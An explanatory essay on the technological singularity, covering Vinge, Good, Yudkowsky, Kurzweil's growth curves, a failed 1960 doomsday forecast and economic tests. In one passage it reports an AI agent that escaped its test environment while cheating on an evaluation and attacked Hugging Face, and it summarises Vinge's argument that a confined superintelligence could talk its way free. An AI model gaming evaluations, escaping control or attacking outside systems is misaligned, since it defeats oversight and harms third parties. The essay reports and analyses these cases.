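# The technological singularity and dependence on software

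## What is the technological singularity, and what did Vernor Vinge argue?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can predict or follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s and made the best-known case for it in 1993. For a long time, mainly science fiction readers and a few enthusiasts used the term. The heads of AI companies now use it in interviews. They disagree about whether the singularity has already begun, and some have contradicted their own earlier remarks.

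Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has given conflicting accounts of whether the singularity has begun. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But by December 2026 he was saying that humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, has made similar claims without reversing himself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes him placing humanity "on the event horizon" in February 2025, and by July 2026 he was writing that we are in the singularity.

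Musk's July post replied to another about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment. The agent was trying to cheat on an evaluation, and it reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson wanted to see an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Altman applies no such test, and Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so there is no way to settle their disagreement.

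### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops giving a usable value. For example, the formula 1/(10 − t), where t is time in years, equals 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9, and 100 at t = 9.99, but it has no value at t = 10 because division by zero is undefined. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite in every year.

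Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and are no longer useful. The event horizon around it is a boundary that no light or other signal can cross from the inside. Vinge used the word as a metaphor for the failure of understanding. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point at which people must discard their models of the world, but he did not claim that any quantity would become infinite.

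The black hole analogy offers more than one way to picture the singularity, which may explain some of the confusion. A distant observer can never see past the horizon, and Vinge wrote from that position. A traveller who falls through the horizon of a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the moment of crossing. Altman takes the traveller's view, writing that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that progress looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back.

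*Superintelligence* is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a lower bar. It means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Altman called the 2025 use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of this.

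*Software dominance* is a working term for a society in which software runs so much that people cannot readily do without it, understand it or overrule it. Such a society could exist without superintelligence, so whether the idea of the singularity helps people understand it does not depend on whether the singularity is coming.

### From von Neumann to *Omni*

The word "singularity" seems to have entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

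Later accounts of the singularity rely heavily on that single sentence, which is weak evidence. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and his wording doesn't make clear whether he or von Neumann came up with the phrase. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. It appears between von Neumann's worry that future generations might lose interest in abstract science and a paragraph about his sense of humour.

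Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, causing an "explosion". He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

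Good's better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than any person and could design machines better than itself. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Whether an explosion follows from the definition is a much harder question than "unquestionably" suggests.

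Good said that last claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the longer extract that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, he adds that it is curious how seldom anyone makes this point outside science fiction. The condition is an odd safeguard, because people would already have to trust the machine to learn from it how to control it. Yet Good began by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, but nobody did.

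Vinge later said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In the central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He predicted that history will then reach a turning point that nobody can see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He saw this as a problem for writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

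In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future but differed on its cause. Von Neumann attributed it to technical progress in general, while Vinge attributed it to the creation of something smarter than a human being, after which the creative impetus would no longer come from people. Vinge had made the point more sharply in 1993, when he wrote that without superhuman intelligence the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That phrase comes close to describing software dominance, but Vinge used it to describe a future without the singularity.

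### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In his abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four ways in which it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
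- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast largely on that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. Those dates were for its creation, not for whatever might follow.

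Vinge knew that the hardware estimate was shaky. At a 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, most participants thought computers would take ten to forty years to match the raw power of the brain. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge conceded, the singularity might never come. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

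Vinge used a comparison to evolution to explain why greater intelligence would change so much. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests everything in the real world, where many animals die. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of animals. It would presumably also create even more intelligent minds, in even less time.

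The comparison is most persuasive for problems that a mind can solve by thinking. It is less persuasive when progress depends on physical processes that faster thinking can't speed up, such as the growth of cells in an experiment. Altman expects AI to bring great progress in medicine, but Sanders reported that he conceded in December 2026 that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data scarce.

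Vinge thought people could not choose to prevent the singularity, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings an advantage in business, war, and even art, so a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This would be true even if every government understood and feared the danger. Vinge gave no example of a ban that failed in this way. His argument is about incentives, and it holds only if whoever breaks a ban gains a great deal and the others cannot catch or stop them in time.

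Altman's position at the end of 2026 partly challenges Vinge's argument. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that although Altman describes himself as a natural-born tech accelerationist, he now wants AI laboratories to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. A laboratory can slow down without simply handing the lead to its rivals only if the limit binds them all. Altman in effect accepts Vinge's diagnosis but rejects his conclusion, whereas Vinge doubted that rivals would keep such an agreement.

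Vinge also had little faith in confining the machine, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given some years, he argued, the prisoner could surely work out "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, so the captors would have only minutes to notice. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted machine, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

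Vinge thought the singularity might lead to human extinction, and he was not sure that this was the most frightening possibility. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He still thought that the people who set off the singularity could have some influence over how it began, even through small actions, but he admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, they may not know which push is the right one.

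### Intelligence amplification

Vinge gave a large part of the essay to *intelligence amplification*, though most later readers remember the computer that wakes up. Intelligence amplification means raising human ability through computers, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate mind. Engineers were already doing it, mostly without seeing it in those terms. Vinge guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought this approach was much easier than building a separate mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human one.

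Parts of Vinge's list of projects have held up well. He wanted interfaces that let people use computers and networks without staying in one place, much as smartphones do now. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. He also complained that the decision-support programs of the time were too "oracular" because they simply gave users answers, and he asked for designs that relied equally on the program's information and the user's guidance.

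Vinge expected the internet to move fastest of all. In support, he wrote that contemporary computer systems "would break under the weight of their own complexity" without the help that administrators and support staff got from the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. When a machine developed a puzzling fault, someone on USENET had usually seen it before. Vinge meant this as evidence of how powerful the network had become. It is equally evidence that by 1993 no single person or office understood such systems well enough to keep them running alone, and that the people who maintained software already relied on other software to do it. The remark was a passing one, and he gave no figures. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version he published that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, praises the internet's power but omits the remark.

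Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safe way to the singularity, but he ended up unconvinced. If only some people could amplify themselves, they would form "a rather sinister elite" and bring with them competitive instincts from millions of years of evolution. A machine built from scratch might be kinder. He also warned of a risk that does not require superintelligence. Software for group decisions might help a team of colleagues work together, but in a political setting the automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

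### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people were using "the singularity" to mean several different things, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to estimate when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

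Yudkowsky credits Vinge with the *event horizon*, a claim about the limits of prediction. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something improves on them the future will differ in kind. The strong form holds that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. For example, anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

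The *intelligence explosion* is Good's claim, and the one that Yudkowsky championed. It holds that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. As in a nuclear chain reaction, the outcome depends on whether that average is above one. If it is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the whole sequence adds up to a single extra improvement. If it is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit.

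The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to 2099. This person is predicting what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, which is impossible if the event horizon claim is true. They are also assuming that those minds will not speed up progress, which is false if the intelligence explosion claim is true.

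Each claim could also be true on its own. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years for the rest of the century and human engineers do all the work. Change would accelerate, but people could forecast it by extending the trend, and no machine would become more intelligent than its makers. Now suppose technology stands still, except that one operation, which no surgeon can repeat, produces a single person far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Nobody could foresee what that person would think of next, but nothing else would speed up. Or suppose that after fifty years of stagnation, one laboratory's machine starts to redesign itself, with a fixed aim that its builders fully understand, such as proving theorems. An intelligence explosion would occur without any earlier acceleration, and people could still predict in outline what the machine would do.

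That last case shows where the strong event-horizon claim is weakest, since a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet on it to win. Hal Finney argued similarly in a 1998 debate, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, that even if people were to superhuman minds as ants are to people, ants manage to predict some of what people do. Vinge did not always allow for such partial prediction. In an interview that Elon University quotes in its profile of him, he called his vision "very narrow", claiming only that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones. He then said that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable", which does not follow from the narrow claim.

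The division also makes Altman easier to understand. *The Gentle Singularity* mentions an event horizon in its opening line, a larval form of self-improvement further on, and "the long arc of exponential technological progress" near the end, and it presents the three claims as a single idea. In December 2026 Altman was mainly worried about prediction. Sanders reports that he wanted a limit on how far AI outgrows people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

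### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

Vinge expected warning signs before the singularity, and several are now visible. He wrote that the idea would loom larger over human affairs until it became commonplace, which has happened.

Vinge also expected automation to reach higher and higher levels of work. In 1993 his examples were programs for algebra and engineering drawing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, using as many as 10,000 AI agents at once. The mathematician Klainerman reports that many younger colleagues now wonder whether the career still makes sense. He thinks they should not lose heart, because the core of mathematics is finding new concepts, not proving theorems. Vinge had further predicted that an ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work. The start-ups that Altman described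 in December 2026, with two or three founders backed by a huge fleet of AI agents, closely match that prediction. Vinge's "true technological unemployment" is harder to find in these examples, since the mathematicians who doubt their prospects still have jobs.

The point beyond which science-fiction writers could not foresee the future has moved closer, and other people now face the same limit. In 1983 Vinge could not see more than a century ahead. In December 2026 Altman said he could make no confident prediction about 2029. Altman sells AI and has reasons to talk this way, so his statement is weaker evidence than a novelist's. Vinge also believed that radical ideas were spreading faster, catching on in about eighteen months rather than decades. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The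 accusation drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman, and politicians began to discuss federal oversight.

These signs are real, but they are weak evidence that the singularity is near. Accelerating change would produce all of them without greater-than-human intelligence, which was central to Vinge's idea of the singularity. His forecast has not failed either. The thirty years in his abstract ended in March 2023, but he committed to a range of 2005 to 2030, which has four years left.

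## What did Ray Kurzweil add, and do his curves support it?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, added graphs and dates to the idea of the singularity. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical profile in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he had already built a reading machine for the blind, widely used speech recognition systems and the first scanner that could interpret print in any typeface. He argued for the singularity in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a long 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and defended his forecasts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

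Vinge had used the steady improvement of hardware to guess when superhuman minds might appear. Kurzweil made the improvement itself his main subject. He thinks it follows a law that predates computers, and that anyone who understands this law can estimate when machines will match people and when they will far surpass them.

### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps make the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips, so better chips make it easier to design better ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, and that money pays for further improvements. Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to life as a whole in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), where he argues that evolution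 produces humans, humans produce technology, and each stage moves faster than the one before.

Sequencing the human genome is one of Kurzweil's better examples of how exponential growth misleads people. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) writes that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many of them scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the job would take 10,000 years. If output doubled every year, it would be finished during the fourteenth year, but would look hopeless for most of that time.

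In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) responds to the usual objection that exponential growth always stops, as it does when rabbits released in Australia run out of food. He accepts this for any single technology, which he says follows an S-curve: growth is slow at first, then very fast, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. But the limits push engineers to look for another method, which begins its own S-curve as the old one flattens. For example, engineers turned to transistors when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum. Kurzweil counts five such methods in a century of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected the law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

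His evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much calculation $1,000 bought. The amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. So growth was faster than exponential, because the growth rate was itself rising. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth and fitted a formula to it:

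calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's printed derivation contains an error. It raises an exponential to a power that increases with time, which makes the growth rate rise linearly instead of exponentially. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because his starting equations do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.

The formula's forecast has been less accurate. For 2025 it gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale that January for $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations per second, roughly 900 times fewer. Nvidia's highest figure, for very low-precision arithmetic, is 1.8 × 10^15, which is still short by a factor of almost 30. Inflation since 2001 changes the comparison by less than a factor of two. Measured from the formula's value for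 2001, computing per dollar has doubled every 15 to 21 months, depending on which Nvidia figure is used. Kurzweil was right that rapid exponential growth would continue longer than doubters expected, but under his formula the doubling time should have fallen below a year, and it got longer instead.

### The dates and the merger

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power to predict when machines would reach human level. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains combined around 2049. By 2005 he had lowered his estimate for one brain to 10^16 and moved the 2023 date to 2020.

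The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Kurzweil replies that this hardly matters, and on his assumptions he is right. A thousandfold error delays the date by only ten years if computing power doubles every year, but by more than seventeen if it doubles every 21 months.

Hardware alone would not be enough, so Kurzweil allowed about ten more years for the software, until around 2030, according to a summary of his position quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on 'The Singularity'* (2005). He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. His better-known date is 2029, which he had already given in 1999. Orf (2026) attributes that date to a threshold of a trillion operations per second, in a *Popular Mechanics* article reprinted in Croatian as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*. That threshold is 20,000 times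 lower than the 2001 estimate for the brain, so the date has changed less than the reasons given for it.

The second date is 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by then people "will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. He is an optimist because of this merger. He expected nonbiological intelligence to grow out of human biology and then join with it, partly through tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels, so civilisation would remain human even when most of its thinking no longer took place in neurons.

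The 2024 book largely keeps this timetable. Its notable change is to concede that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, although the theory would predict faster growth.

Kurzweil and Vinge mean different things by the singularity. For Vinge, it depended on the creation of minds greater than human. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that AI in Vinge's fiction usually becomes godlike almost immediately after crossing some threshold. Kurzweil sees greater minds as a further stage in a process that has been speeding up since the first cells. Vinge thought nobody could predict what would happen after the singularity, while Kurzweil thinks people can reason about it, much as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole.

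Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about who will be in charge. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control", and he called it an illusion that people have a hand on the plug. This did not alarm him, because he expected people who merged with the machines to keep up. Those who declined would live among "transcendent servants" that needed only a trivial part of their power to meet human needs. His reassurance depends on people being able to merge with machines before machines surpass them. The AI systems of 2026 run in data centres, and people use them by typing and talking. If such systems surpass people first, Vinge's worry still applies, and Kurzweil's curves don't address it.

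### Why an exponential has no singular point

Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, so it has no special date at which it takes off. With the vertical axis rescaled, any part of the curve looks like any other part of the same length. Double exponential growth has a rising growth rate, but it too gives a finite number for every date.

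A *finite-time singularity*, in which a formula's value goes to infinity at a definite date, needs stronger feedback than exponential growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows continuously at 5% a year, its size after t years is e^(0.05t). If its growth rate is instead 5% times its current size, the rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles, and its size after t years is 1/(1 − 0.05t).

| Year | Constant 5% growth | Growth rate of 5% × size | Growth rate in the second case |
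|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The second kind of growth is hyperbolic. Its first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Nothing real can become infinite, which means a hyperbolic curve that fits the past must fail before the date when it would reach infinity.

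In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere and says that his metaphor is the event horizon, not the point of infinity. But the effect on people changes along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. When the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the consequences were far larger.

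That is a reasonable defence, but it defines the singularity by a threshold that somebody has to choose rather than by the shape of the curve. Kurzweil sets the date at 2045 because he expects a billionfold increase in intelligence by then. If he had chosen a millionfold increase, the same curve would have given an earlier date, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either threshold.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

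A real hyperbolic forecast came due a few weeks ago. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* whose title announced doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to this formula:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

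Since the exponent is almost 1, the rule is roughly to divide 179 billion by the number of years left. It matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average, across two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. The precise day was partly a joke, because the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

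They also proposed a mechanism to explain their curve. Animal populations that compete for food grow more slowly as they become crowded. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at dealing with nature, live better and grow faster still. On this view, technology would keep pace with population growth and nobody would starve. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death".

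For decades the formula matched new population data well. In 1987 Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the two diverged only around 2000. The formula gives a population of about 205 billion for the start of 2026, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion when the doomsday date passed.

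*End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the model lacked a limit on resources. Any such model does need one, but this trend ended because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more able to control their fertility. Scarcity didn't cause the change, since food production rose and death rates fell. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and is now below 1%. Under the formula, it would have reached 3.7% by 2000 and 14% by 2020. The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate decades before it appeared in the population totals.

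Kurzweil's law does not predict infinity, so the failure of von Foerster's forecast does not refute him. But his argument also uses a feedback loop to explain a long run of data. Von Foerster's loop failed because it assumed that people who could support more children would have them, which nobody had thought to question. Kurzweil's loop depends on a similar assumption, that cheaper computing will keep increasing people's ability to improve the world, including their ability to make better computers.

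### Milestones that lead to the present

Besides the plot of computers, Kurzweil drew one of major advances from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion and the first humans to the computer. It showed the time between advances shrinking from billions of years to a few. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, saw a version of it at a talk. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking the points that fitted his curve.

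Lanier showed how easy this would be. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions and conclude that space exploration was dying. An optimist could plot the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and gay rights and find exponential growth in moral concern, heading for a singularity in about 1969. Lanier, who was nine that year, recalled how depressed people were when the singularity did not arrive. He also imagined dinosaurs extrapolating their growth and predicting descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

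Kurzweil answered in *One Half of an Argument* that adding more points makes his trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from 1901 could beat a computer from 2001. He added that better performance for the same price always helps a technology, whereas larger size may not help a dinosaur. This is a good answer for the computer plot, where the points are machines with known speeds and prices. It doesn't help the plot of life's history, because nobody can measure how much of an advance the Cambrian explosion was or say whether it belongs on the same scale as the World Wide Web. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil had used, argued that the same points could fit an S-curve, in which case the pace of change would soon peak and fall.

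The milestone plot has another defect, which the writers Kevin Kelly and Kevin Drum pointed out. Its horizontal axis shows how many years ago each advance happened, on a logarithmic scale, so each step along the axis divides the number of years by ten. Suppose the great advances came 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is 90% of the time that remained until the present, so the points form a straight line and the gaps shrink toward zero as they near the present. This is the hyperbolic pattern again, with the singularity at the date of the chart. A historian in 1900 who remembered recent inventions better than ancient ones could have drawn the same line, with the singularity in 1900.

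Drum extended Kurzweil's line towards the present, and Kelly used the result in an essay called *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil replied that the extension was "utterly invalid", because nobody can extend a line on that kind of chart. He wrote that the milestone charts were meant only to show that change had sped up. He thought a forecast might be valid on a chart with an ordinary time axis, and he had printed such a chart elsewhere in the book. His reply largely concedes the point, since readers who took the sweep of evolution as evidence for 2045 were relying on charts that he says can't be used to predict a date.

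His claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress has the same problem. According to a summary of one of his talks (Long Now, 2005), he assumes the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. The total is about 20,000 years if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, but about 14,800 if the growth is added up continuously. Both calculations treat "a year of progress" as a unit, but it isn't one, unlike calculations per second per dollar.

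### The missing acceleration in the economy

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil made a forecast that can be checked against economic data. He wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, that the underlying rate would keep rising, and that recessions were likely to be shallow and short. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found that annual growth from 2002 to 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those years. FAI notes that later reprints of the essay left out the key paragraph.

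Kurzweil argues in the 2024 book that official statistics miss most of the benefit. A smartphone does far more than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student but adds only a few hundred dollars to national output. Social media earned about $36 billion in American advertising revenue, while the time people spent on it would be worth more than $1 trillion a year at the minimum wage. The second figure is shaky because it depends on the assumptions that people would otherwise have been earning money and that they value every minute. FAI also offers the simpler explanation that the next tenfold improvement in computing may be worth less to people than the last one.

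Kurzweil's point still has some merit, because national output measures what people pay for software, not what they would lose without it. A society could come to depend on free or cheap programs for most of what it does while its growth rate stayed at 2%. Slow growth is therefore evidence against an economic singularity, but not against software dominance.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus ran a broader test. He reasoned that if machines were starting to replace labour in a self-reinforcing way, several changes would appear before growth exploded. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six, including faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to the owners of capital, more capital per unit of output, and a growing share of computers and software within that capital.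 Most of his tests did not support an approaching singularity. Productivity growth was slowing, and capital was falling slightly relative to output. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were rising, but so slowly that either would take a century or more to become dominant.

These tests are better at detecting Kurzweil's singularity than Vinge's. Decades of data should show a long, smooth acceleration, but if the change comes from a machine that crosses a threshold and then improves itself, the economy might look ordinary until shortly beforehand. Nordhaus's data also predate the recent advances in AI.

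The Stanford lab now updates the indicators regularly, scoring each one by fixed rules, and it warns that even a full set of positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming. Recent American data have divided economists. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw a productivity take-off because the economy had kept growing in 2025 although official estimates of the jobs it added had fallen from 584,000 to 181,000. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that Brynjolfsson's reading is risky because firms that shed surplus workers after a disruption also produce more per hour, without any new technology. Capital growth had also slowed, which is hard to reconcile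 with heavy investment in replacing labour.

Forecasts for the next few years differ even more. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic's institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model American growth to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in their modest scenario, while the economy grows by 15% a year in their extreme one. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. They believe the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and doubt only that it will reach the economy so quickly.

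### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *Singularity draft review* (2005) that people who live among computers see very rapid progress, while transport and much else have hardly improved. His copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He could have downloaded many other books in that time. Kurzweil's answer to this kind of complaint was that communication now meets many of the needs that transport used to. That is true of meetings, but less so of printed books, which still have to be shipped.

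Quiggin found only the appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously, and he asked what cheap computing would do to the rest of the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before and the elasticity is 1. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half and computing takes up more of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

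When this repeats for decades, the outcome depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, more and more of the economy becomes digital and improves as fast as computers do. This had already happened to digital communications, where progress jumped from 4–5% a year to about 70% around 1990. If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free but almost irrelevant to growth, which then depends on everything that computers haven't changed. Only a value very close to 1 gives the steady growth of about 3% that people were used to, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the true value was a little above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out a great acceleration.

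In October 2026, after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas's argument, Quiggin reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The subtitle said that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil in one respect, because the predicted date for fusion keeps moving, while he has stuck to 2029 since 1999.

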